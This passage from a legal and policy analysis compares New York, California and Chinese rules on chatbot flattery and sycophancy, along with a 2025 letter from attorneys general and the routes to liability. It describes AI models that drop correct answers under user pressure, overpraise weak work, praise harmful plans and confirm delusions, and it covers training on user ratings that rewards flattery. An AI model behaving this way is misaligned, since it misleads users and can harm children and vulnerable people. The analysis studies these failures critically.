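Removing the safety limit instead broadened the ban. The amended texts give no reason for the change, so the two explanations here are guesses. CCIA had complained that nobody could objectively decide when a reply put flattery above safety, so the drafters may have removed the comparison to simplify the clause. They may also have thought a broad ban acceptable once the bill no longer allowed private lawsuits, since the attorney general can ignore trivial cases.

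The change seems to have attracted little notice. FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) dates the final amendment to 1 June. Three days later CCIA (2026), one of the bill's main opponents, wrote to the legislature again and still quoted the clause with its safety limit. It was therefore opposing a narrower ban than the one legislators were about to pass. The Assembly approved the bill unanimously the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

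### Four replies to a pupil

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo uses a general AI assistant for homework, and its operator hasn't checked users' ages. The ban plainly applies to the operator, so whether the operator violates it depends on what "flattery or sycophancy" means. Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, and flattery ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise.

The mildest case is a reply that opens with "good question". The remark is fair and probably lawful if the pupil has noticed a real puzzle, but it is empty and looks more like flattery if the assistant praises every question, even a simple multiplication problem. Popular AI (*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 2026) considers the reply "That's a smart question" and finds no direct answer in the law. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over such a remark, but the text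 doesn't rule out a suit.

The amendment matters most when an assistant praises a weak essay. If the assistant calls an essay brilliant when a teacher would fail it, the praise is excessive on any ordinary reading. The January bill would have allowed this praise because a bad essay endangers nobody, but the enacted clause bans it. To enforce the ban, the attorney general would need someone to judge the essay. Feedback such as "You've chosen a good topic, but the second paragraph needs evidence" should be legal if both halves are true.

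In the third reply, the pupil insists that antibiotics cure flu, and the assistant apologises and withdraws its correct answer. Researchers would call this sycophancy, but the reply contains no praise, and in everyday use sycophancy suggests fawning on someone powerful. The operator could call the reply an ordinary mistake, which the law doesn't ban. The attorney general could answer that "sycophancy" must cover something that "flattery" doesn't, or the legislature would not have used both words. Investigators could also repeat the question without the objection to show that the assistant could answer it correctly. The clause probably covers this reply, but a court that relied on an old dictionary might disagree. The January bill would have covered it only if the false belief was dangerous, as it might be with antibiotics but not with the date of a battle.

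Support for a harmful plan is the easiest of the four cases. If the pupil plans to eat nothing for three days before a swimming race and the assistant praises their discipline, both versions of the flattery clause apply, and so does a separate ban on promoting disordered eating. If the pupil instead plans to fight a classmate, the flattery clause may be the only one that applies, because the final version no longer lists physical harm to others. The clause would cover a reply such as "that takes real courage", but not one that helped with the plan without praising it.

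### Defining flattery in a statute

These cases suggest that a definition should exclude trivial compliments but cover harmful flattery. A safety limit like the one in the January bill excludes remarks such as "good question", but it also permits inflated praise for schoolwork. It would probably miss flattery that causes harm gradually, when no single reply puts anyone in danger. A qualifier, such as "excessively" in a California bill's "excessively sycophantic", excludes trivial remarks but leaves the company to guess how much is excessive.

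A definition could instead rely on how the chatbot's judgement changes. For example, a reply might count as sycophantic if the chatbot changed a factual answer, or its assessment of a piece of work, to match what the user wanted to hear, without new evidence. Existing tests that vary the user's stated view could check for this. The definition would need a second part to cover chatbots that praise everything equally, which testers could detect by submitting strong and weak essays and comparing the praise.

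This approach fits poorly with a ban like New York's. Tests of this kind measure a tendency over many replies, and almost no chatbot would score zero. A law that used them would have to set an acceptable rate, and operators would have to keep measuring to know whether they were below it, which would come close to a monitoring duty.

The attorney general could take steps toward this without a new bill, because the law allows rules "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" it. Even a list of examples would help, particularly if it included homework feedback.

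### The case for the ban and industry's objections

The sponsors spoke mostly about suicide and false friendship. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez said companion chatbots were endangering young people. In the same announcement, Attorney General Letitia James, whose office worked on the bill, cited the dangerous content children encounter while using chatbots. Assembly member Alex Bores told colleagues about Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

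None of this explains why a chatbot should not overpraise an essay. Common Sense Media comes closer. It argues that chatbots simulate intimacy through "persistent validation" and constant availability, which can speed up a child's attachment and displace real relationships. If that is right, compliments that are harmless individually can cause harm as they accumulate, and a ban limited to dangerous replies would apply too late. The argument is plausible, but it supports a rule against persistent flattery better than one that applies "at any point".

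Industry's main complaint is that the ban is vague, and CCIA argues that a company can't determine in advance whether it complies. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, adds that one user might find "please" and "thank you" polite and another might find them sycophantic. That example is weak, because ordinary politeness doesn't assess the user or their ideas. Companies have also defined sycophancy themselves. OpenAI wrote a rule against it in its Model Spec, and Anthropic built a classifier to count it. Clear cases therefore exist, but the companies' definitions rely on context and judgement, and neither company risks $25,000 if it misapplies its own definition.

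ITIF also argues that users prefer sycophantic chatbots, citing the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues. But the same study found that flattery left people less willing to apologise, so a child's enjoyment of flattery is poor evidence that it is good for the child. ITIF also cites Anthropic as finding that only 9 per cent of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic, but that figure is a share of conversations about personal guidance. ITIF would prefer settings that let parents restrict sycophantic language, but these would help only children whose parents know about the problem and find the setting.

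The objection about education is harder to dismiss. CCIA warns that the law would in effect eliminate tutors that adapt to the pupil and special education tools that use emotion to motivate learners. The Business Council adds that poorer pupils, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose most. CCIA probably exaggerates, because a tutor can still adjust its explanations and give accurate encouragement, and the final version added the exception for research assistance. But a cautious company may remove nearly all praise rather than defend each compliment, and some pupils need encouragement to continue. The law would make a tutor worse if it led the tutor to say only "correct" when a child with a reading disorder finishes a first page.

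CCIA also wanted the ban to protect only children under 13, arguing that older teenagers use the internet differently. That limit would have excluded a 16-year-old boy whose mother's letter Hochul read from at the signing. He had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The Business Council's last complaint is that a company can be liable without deceiving anyone and gets no chance to correct a violation before the attorney general sues. It proposed protecting companies whose chatbots clearly disclose that they are AI. This would do little about flattery, since such labels made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Giving companies time to correct violations is a better idea because it would reward those that monitor their chatbots, although it would have to exclude serious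 cases such as encouragement of self-harm.

### Free speech

ITIF argues that a government probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech when it decides which content harms children. Brinsa reports a similar concern from Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. The argument fits the flattery clause well, because whether the clause applies depends on what a reply says about the user. For example, the law may prohibit an assistant from calling a pupil's essay brilliant but allows it to call the essay poor.

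Courts have been sceptical of such rules even when they protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not proved that the games caused harm. New York's experimental evidence about flattery concerns how people judge their own disputes, not harm to children. The Court upheld age checks for sexual websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but that ruling relied on the states' long-recognised power to keep sexual material from minors, and nobody has recognised a similar power over flattery.

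Vagueness raises a separate constitutional problem. The Supreme Court struck down a rule against groups "annoying" passers-by in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971) because people differ about what annoys them. A ban on flattery raises the same problem because people also differ about what flatters them.

New York could reply that it is regulating the design of a product. No employee wrote the compliment or wanted to express it, and the company may not know that the chatbot produced it. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. The state could also point out that the ban leaves the assistant free to discuss any subject and to give deserved praise. This is a serious defence, but it requires a court to read "flattery" narrowly, as undeserved praise. Otherwise, the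 clause looks vulnerable. If a court struck it down, the other eleven items could survive, because the law provides that an invalid part doesn't affect the rest.

### Challenges, rules and federal override

As of 30 October, Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) had found no ruling or regulation applying the law to a specific product. On 4 November, Brinsa described a court challenge as a possibility. The attorney general may issue rules before the law takes effect but is not required to, so operators could have to start complying in January without official guidance on what counts as flattery.

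The federal government may try to overturn the law. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (Axios, 2025) notes that President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calls for a federal law to replace many of them. It exempts child safety laws from the proposed replacement, but not expressly from the lawsuits. New York's ban is a child safety law in title and purpose, but its age checks also affect adults, and opponents could challenge it on that ground.

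Congress could override the ban directly. According to ITIF, the House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, called the KIDS Act but unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name. In April, a Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions. Whether a federal law displaced New York's would depend on its wording, since Congress can either allow states to set stricter rules or forbid them to. Levy reported on the day of the signing that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

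## Companion chatbot duties in California and China

New York's ban penalises operators for flattering replies, largely regardless of their efforts to prevent them. California and China regulate operators' own conduct more closely, requiring them to assess risks before launching a companion chatbot, watch for users in danger and intervene when they find them. Both jurisdictions' rules also name flattery, but the surrounding wording limits what they cover.

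### California's first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025. The bill's text, *Companion chatbots* (LegiScan, 2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This probably includes a general assistant that people confide in. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it might not cover the pharmacy chain's flu chatbot.

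The law is mainly about suicide. An operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. It must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

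SB 243 does not mention flattery or dependence. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but this number is a poor measure of how well a chatbot treats people. If a chatbot agreed with a despairing user that nothing would improve, and so made no referral, the operator would report fewer referrals.

The legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same year. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), it would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Assembly reprinted in a later analysis, he said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology, and promised to work on a new bill based on SB 243.

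### Adam's Law

The new bill, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI over his suicide. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

The law protects users under 18. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must determine users' ages, mainly from data that operating systems and app stores supply, or else give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children out has to explain publicly how it checks ages, but escapes nearly everything else. One that lets them in must, from 1 July 2027:

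- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds;
- publish a child safety policy that describes, at a high level, how the chatbot's design prevents harm;
- follow a crisis protocol, which includes notifying a parent or offering the child a direct connection to a helpline if there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm;
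- switch off memory and push notifications by default, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes these settings;
- take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output, from encouraging self-harm to claiming to be conscious.

Independent audits come later. By January 2028 the attorney general must also open a channel for complaints from the public.

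The changeover may leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without delaying when the deletion takes effect. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the duty to give reminders every three hours would lapse six months before the new limits replace it. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and most operators will probably keep the reminders anyway.

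The default settings may reduce flattery more than they appear to. Stored user profiles can make a model more sycophantic, and distorted beliefs tend to build up over long exchanges. A chatbot that keeps no memory of earlier conversations and stops after an hour has less opportunity to cause either problem. Operators may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only with effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot using it to "reinforce, recall, or extend" earlier conversations on risky topics. The law also lets a chatbot remember whatever is necessary for a child's safety, which avoids the problem in New York of a chatbot forgetting a peanut allergy.

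### Flattery in one list and not the other

Adam's Law lists 14 outputs that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". A public prosecutor therefore does not have to show that either one caused severe psychological harm.

The phrase "disproportionate to the context" improves on New York's wording. It allows a chatbot to express delight when a child with a reading disability finishes a first page, but not to call a failing essay brilliant.

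However, the clause omits the word "sycophancy", which New York included, so it probably misses a chatbot that gives in to a pupil about antibiotics without praising the pupil. A prosecutor might be able to challenge the advice about leftover tablets under another item on the list, which covers attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child's health. No item would apply if the chatbot abandoned a correct date in a history lesson because a pupil disagreed. California's rule thus covers ordinary flattery but leaves out much of what researchers measure as sycophancy. The list is similarly narrow on deception. It includes claims to be human, sentient or capable of emotion, and claims to understand the child through a special relationship, but no general rule against misleading children.

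The risk assessment is based on a different list, which consists of four "covered harms": foreseeable physical or financial harm, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Because flattery is not on this list, an operator could complete its assessment without mentioning flattery and still be liable for failing to prevent it.

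The "reasonable child" standard could cause a further problem. Children who are already ill are most at risk from a chatbot that confirms their fears, but an operator might argue that an ordinary child would have dismissed the replies. The standard does not apply to physical harm, so a chatbot that praised a 15-year-old for fasting would raise the issue of a covered harm regardless of what a typical teenager would do.

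### A flattering update under Adam's Law

Suppose that in September 2027 a company releases an update much like OpenAI's of April 2025 to a popular general chatbot that teenagers can use. The company trained the new model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the model praises nearly everything.

#### Whether it is a substantial modification

The law defines a substantial modification as "a new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". A court should find the change material if the flattery is as heavy as it was in 2025, even though the company will argue that the chatbot has the same features and only its tone is different. A chatbot that used to give honest feedback on essays and now gives none performs worse at something people use it for.

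A company has to decide before release whether an update is material, which can be hard to judge. OpenAI expected its own update to be subtle and had no test that would have shown otherwise. An operator in the same position could conclude in good faith that it needed no assessment, even though only an assessment would have revealed the need for one. The safe course is to run an inexpensive sycophancy test on every update to find out which ones are material, but the law doesn't require this. It also doesn't address a series of small updates that each make the chatbot slightly more flattering but aren't material individually.

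A chatbot that was already flattering users in June 2027 needs no assessment until it changes. Earlier versions of the bill required an annual assessment and contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to minors, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' bill tracker (2026). The final text contains neither. The annual assessment would have been the more useful of the two here, because it would have made operators examine unchanged chatbots.

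#### What the assessment would contain

If the update counts, the company must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm and describe the methods. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and if it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. The last requirement is sensible because a company can train its model to do well on a public benchmark.

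The company could test whether the chatbot encourages starvation, drug use or delusions, find no increase, and do nothing more. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which flattery left people less willing to apologise after a quarrel, would be hard to present as evidence of severe harm. But the child safety policy must also describe the measures against each of the 14 outputs, so the company would have to publish at least a sentence on how it prevents disproportionate flattery. Parents and journalists could cite that sentence against the company if its chatbot then praised every essay excessively.

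#### Whether the company took reasonable measures

Liability for the flattery itself depends on what the company did to prevent it, so monitoring the chatbot helps the company's defence here, unlike in New York. If the company tested for flattery, watched for it in use and retrained the model when flattery became more frequent, it has a good defence even though some flattering replies got through. A company that never tested will struggle to explain why, since researchers published suitable tests in 2023.

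The law contains no express duty to search live conversations for flattery or to withdraw a flattering model. The requirement to take "reasonable measures" may amount to such a duty in practice, because it continues after launch and leaving a known problem alone for months would be hard to justify as reasonable. An operator must also accept incident reports from outsiders. This may work better for children than for adults, because a teacher who reads a pupil's essay can complain even if the pupil is pleased.

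Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If the update overpraised 2,000 Californian children, the penalty for one negligent violation could reach $10 million. New York's maximum is higher, at $25,000, but its law doesn't specify what to count, whereas California's counts affected children. A child can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm has to reach "serious emotional distress", so a pupil with an inflated opinion of an essay has no case.

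The law could also delay a fix. An overnight rewrite of the system prompt, like OpenAI's in April 2025, is a substantial modification if it materially changes the chatbot's performance, and the law has no exception for emergencies. Restoring the previous version should be easier, since the company could presumably rely on its existing assessment.

#### What an auditor could see

An audit would probably come too late. For chatbots already on the market, the first is due by 1 January 2029, some 16 months after this update, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Later audits follow every two years. A substantial modification needs an extra audit before release only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. If the operator overlooked flattery in that assessment, the assessment would not trigger the audit that might have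 caught the omission.

The auditor is entitled to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit and must describe the operator's internal controls for each set of duties, including those on outputs. If the operator had no test for flattery, a competent auditor would notice that there was no control to describe. An operator that relied on user ratings would be harder to catch, because its records would contain many favourable ratings and the auditor would have to know that flattery raises them.

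The law does not expressly entitle the auditor to run experiments on the model or read conversations. An auditor can argue with the public chatbot like anyone else, but would need the company's cooperation to compare it with a version the company has withdrawn. The public gets a high-level summary of the audit, while the attorney general gets a fuller summary and can demand the report itself for cause.

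SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on a separate bill on AI auditors. That bill became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the second version will probably apply. It omits the first version's rules on auditors' independence and its requirement to certify results under penalty of perjury, presumably because the auditor law regulates auditors directly.

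Industry groups objected to an earlier draft of SB 1119, according to a California Assembly analysis. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties overly prescriptive and burdensome, the trade group TechNet said they overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network said startups would bear disproportionate costs. The final law partly addresses the last two objections by deleting the overlapping duties and postponing audits for smaller operators.

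### The other state laws

Several states have chosen lighter or narrower rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York's 2025 companion law has transparency and safety provisions similar to SB 243's. Utah has rules for mental health chatbots, and Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that customers could mistake for a person. Connecticut differs most from California because its test is what a chatbot is "capable of". Under this kind of test, which California's vetoed AB 1064 also used, careful testing does not protect an operator if the chatbot can still produce the forbidden output. The test is easy to enforce because an investigator can often provoke a bad reply within hours, but that also means it suits only short lists of grave harms. Every current chatbot is capable of flattery, so including flattery on such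 a list would ban them all. California could include flattery among its 14 outputs because it requires only reasonable measures.

### China's measures

China's rules apply to adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025. It and four other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), describes the measures as the first Chinese rules whose central concern is the influence an AI system gains over people by acting human. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text.

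The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. They exclude customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. The draft did not require the interaction to be continuing. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot, though they doubted that the regulator wanted this.

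The final wording excludes the flu exchange, which is a single medical question. It is less clear whether it covers a general assistant that someone starts confiding in every evening. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese standards. It would treat a dialogue as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". A language model infers a user's mood from the text and adapts to it without a separate emotion detector, so the classification would depend largely on whether that counts as recognition.

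#### The clause on excessive catering

Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, which is close to the ordinary meaning of sycophancy. But the same item also mentions inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging users' real relationships, and translators join these parts differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts "and" before the last part, while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an English account on a Chinese government website, puts "or". In City-Yuwa's Japanese version, the catering causes the dependence and damages the relationships.

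Suppose a companion app tells a lonely user every night for a month that the user's friends are jealous and not worth the trouble. If the parts of the rule are alternatives, the provider breaks it as soon as the app's agreement with the user becomes excessive, and China's ban on flattery is broader than New York's, since it protects adults too. If the parts form a sequence, a regulator has to show that the user became dependent and lost friends as a result. The sequence seems the more natural reading, because the next item in the article has the same structure, with manipulation leading to an unreasonable decision that harms the user's interests. But Chinese regulators have wide discretion, so a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading.

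#### Watching for dependence and distress

Article 10 comes closer than anything in the American or European rules to a plain duty to monitor and correct behavioural failures. Throughout the life of the service, a provider must strengthen its safety monitoring, promptly find and correct what City-Yuwa translates as "systematic errors", deal with incidents and keep logs. Lawyers could argue about what counts as an "error", as they might under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. The word "systematic" supports including sycophancy, since a model that agrees with nearly every user errs in one direction, and a provider would find it awkward to argue that only random mistakes count.

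The same article forbids providers from designing the service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction. A company that makes its chatbot flattering to keep people talking may break that rule, and one whose chatbot becomes flattering by accident has to find and correct the problem. Many other rules cover only deliberate flattery or only accidental flattery.

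When a provider notices that something is wrong, its duties depend on what it has noticed.

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme swings of mood | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI |
| More than two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time |
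| Serious financial loss, or a clear threat to life such as self-harm | Help, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| A major safety risk in the service itself | Restrict functions or suspend the service, and keep records |

The remedy for dependence looks too weak. Someone who has talked to the same character for months knows that it is a machine, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect much from labels identifying it as one. Few people will see the two-hour reminder, because only continuous use counts towards it and, according to Sixth Tone, users of the companion app Xingye and its overseas version spent an average of a little over 70 minutes a day on them. The duty to correct systematic errors is more promising because it targets the chatbot's behavior.

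#### Security assessments and penalties

A provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial regulator when it launches a service or adds features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover training data, the handling of users in extreme situations, hours of use, users' ages, complaints, and the correction of major problems. It need not include how often the chatbot agrees with users when it shouldn't.

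An update like OpenAI's might not trigger an assessment in China. It would change the service, but a new balance of reward signals is probably not new technology. California's test would be more likely to cover it, because that test applies to material changes in functionality or performance. But Chinese regulators don't have to wait for a lawsuit or an auditor. They review the reports every year, can order a new assessment whenever they think one is necessary, and can inspect a provider that has failed to carry one out.

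The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan when someone's life or health has suffered, although other laws may add to them. The bigger threat is that regulators can order a service to stop, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

Companies seem to have taken the threat seriously. On the day the measures took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas, which millions of users had built relationships with, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Users had ten days' notice, five fewer than OpenAI gave before it retired GPT-4o. The measures require a provider to announce a closure in advance where it can, but they set no minimum notice period and include no provision for helping users who are attached to the service.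 The measures may therefore have hurt users who were already dependent, although they were meant to protect people from dependence.

Two Chinese scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), find other weaknesses in the final text. They argue that it defines some concepts poorly, leaves unclear which companies it regulates, and identifies vulnerable people by a single criterion, age. Minors and the elderly get special protections, but a 35-year-old with a psychotic illness gets only the general ones. Dong and Wang propose considering mental condition as well, and setting separate duties for companies that offer a service directly and those that supply it indirectly. Separate duties would help settle which company must fix a sycophantic model when one company built it and another put it in an app.

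#### The privacy objection

To notice dependence or despair, a provider must examine what people write in some of their most private conversations. China's draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* described the draft as making psychological harm a first-order safety issue, and The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* described the result as a new layer of psychological monitoring.

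Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft rules caused heated discussion among China's AI community. One rule would have required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. For companionship services, the draft would also have let guardians receive summaries of a child's chats.

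The final measures are less intrusive than the draft. They no longer require a human to take over, and they give guardians only an overview of how a child uses the service. They also drop the express duty to assess emotions. But Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, still describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress, and a provider could hardly meet its duties to identify risks and call an emergency contact without trying to detect it. The duty regarding dependence has become less certain. It applies when the provider "discovers" signs of dependence, and a provider that would rather not discover them has less reason to look than it had under the draft.

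Wrongly flagging a user as suicidal can do harm when the provider responds by calling a relative. Sixth Tone puts Xingye's monthly users at 4.6 million in December 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the same share applied to Xingye's monthly users, a detector that caught 95 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other users would correctly flag about 6,600 people and wrongly flag about 46,000. If the provider acted on every flag, seven in eight calls would give a relative false information about a private matter. The measures reduce this danger by requiring contact only when the threat is clear, but a provider that waits for clear signs will reach some people too late.

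Privacy protections in the measures will also make it difficult for independent researchers to count sycophantic replies, because providers may not give users' conversations to third parties without explicit consent or legal authority. A rule in the draft might have helped to prevent such replies by requiring each user's separate consent before a provider trained its model on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the regulator would soften this rule because nearly all companies rely on such data. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, so providers can still train their chatbots on other conversation data, including what users say they like.

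## The attorneys general's letter and the chatbot lawsuits

New York and California have passed laws against flattering chatbots, but companies may owe a similar duty under state law that mostly predates chatbots by decades. Every US state has rules on defective products, negligence and misleading business practices, and these can apply to chatbots. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, warned 13 companies that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already break those rules.

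### The letter

The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and makers of companion apps such as Replika. In their letter of 9 December, the attorneys general (2025) call a model sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They add that it may do this by exploiting its human evaluators' quirks, especially by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions or reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended".

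Much of this wording comes from OpenAI's own account of the flattering GPT-4o update, so OpenAI would find it awkward to call the definition too vague to follow. The definition also clearly covers flattery that a company produced by accident. Its weakness is the word "single-mindedly", which hardly describes a chatbot that gives in to one user in ten, even though that chatbot is sycophantic by any researcher's test.

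The attorneys general define "delusional" outputs as those that are false or likely to mislead the user, including ones that make the chatbot seem human. This definition covers every factual mistake and most deception of users, but not a model's deception of its developer's testers. The attorneys general don't mention reward hacking by name, but they blame training that rewards thumbs-up ratings.

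The attorneys general list four kinds of legal duty: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They also mention criminal laws against encouraging crime or suicide, and state rules that require a licence to give mental health advice. They write that after release the company has "to continue to monitor for and remediate harmful outputs". They cite no statute for this duty but infer it from the general ones, and a court would have to agree with that inference.

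The letter ends with 16 demands. Among other things, companies should:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results;
- publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, for example within 24 hours for high-risk ones, and log incidents publicly;
- recall a product if they cannot stem dangerous outputs;
- submit to independent audits that regulators can review, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish without permission;
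- tell users directly if they were exposed to potentially harmful outputs;
- name the executives responsible, and keep decisions about safety separate from those about revenue.

The recall demand goes further than anything OpenAI promised after April 2025, although the attorneys general don't specify how many dangerous outputs a company can fail to stop before it must issue a recall. The demand to notify users could cause needless alarm. Harmful conversations are rare enough that most of a detector's flags are likely to be false, so a company that notified every flagged user would alarm many people for each one it helped.

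None of the letter's 16 demands is binding. Attorneys general can sue under existing law, and the letter is a threat to do so, but it can't create new duties. It may still matter as evidence, because a company that received it can't easily claim later that it didn't know flattery could be dangerous.

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). Kentucky sued the companion-app maker Character Technologies on 8 January, before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Seven of these ten states had signed the letter. Matthew Platkin co-led the letter as New Jersey's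 attorney general. He now represents campaign groups that are suing five AI companies over uncontrolled agents, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Four routes to liability

Suppose the hypothetical user who was hospitalized after a chatbot confirmed their delusions for six weeks lives in California and wants to sue the developer. They could make four kinds of claim, each with its own requirements, though the details vary by state.

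#### Design defect

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. It is also defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under this second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits. Many other states instead require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

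For a sycophantic chatbot, the user may easily identify the alternative as a version of the model not trained on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had such an alternative in April 2025, since it restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

Liability for a design defect is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or knew of the danger. Monitoring data can still help prove the case. Records of how often the chatbot confirmed users' delusions would show how risky the design was, and successful retraining would show that a safer design was feasible.

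#### Failure to warn

For a failure-to-warn claim, the user has to prove that the chatbot carried a risk ordinary users would not recognise, that the developer knew of it or could have known from the science of the time, that the developer gave no adequate warning, and that this contributed to the injury. The user could use the developer's monitoring records to prove that it knew. If it kept none, the user could cite published research to show that it could have known, since Sharma and colleagues had described sycophancy in 2023.

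The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Someone who already believes in a plot is unlikely to stop because of small print under the chat window. The user's best argument may be that a clear warning would have alerted a relative or the psychiatrist. Even a successful claim might change little, because a company can add a warning and leave the chatbot as flattering as before.

#### Negligence

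A negligence claim requires a duty to take reasonable care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. A court would compare the developer's conduct with what a reasonably careful company would have done, given the risks it could foresee.

A developer that tested for flattery, sampled real conversations and retrained the model has good evidence of care. But monitoring also creates strong evidence against a developer that found its chatbot confirming delusions in March and left it unchanged until September. If the developer consciously disregarded the danger, a California jury could also award punitive damages, which can greatly exceed the claimant's losses.

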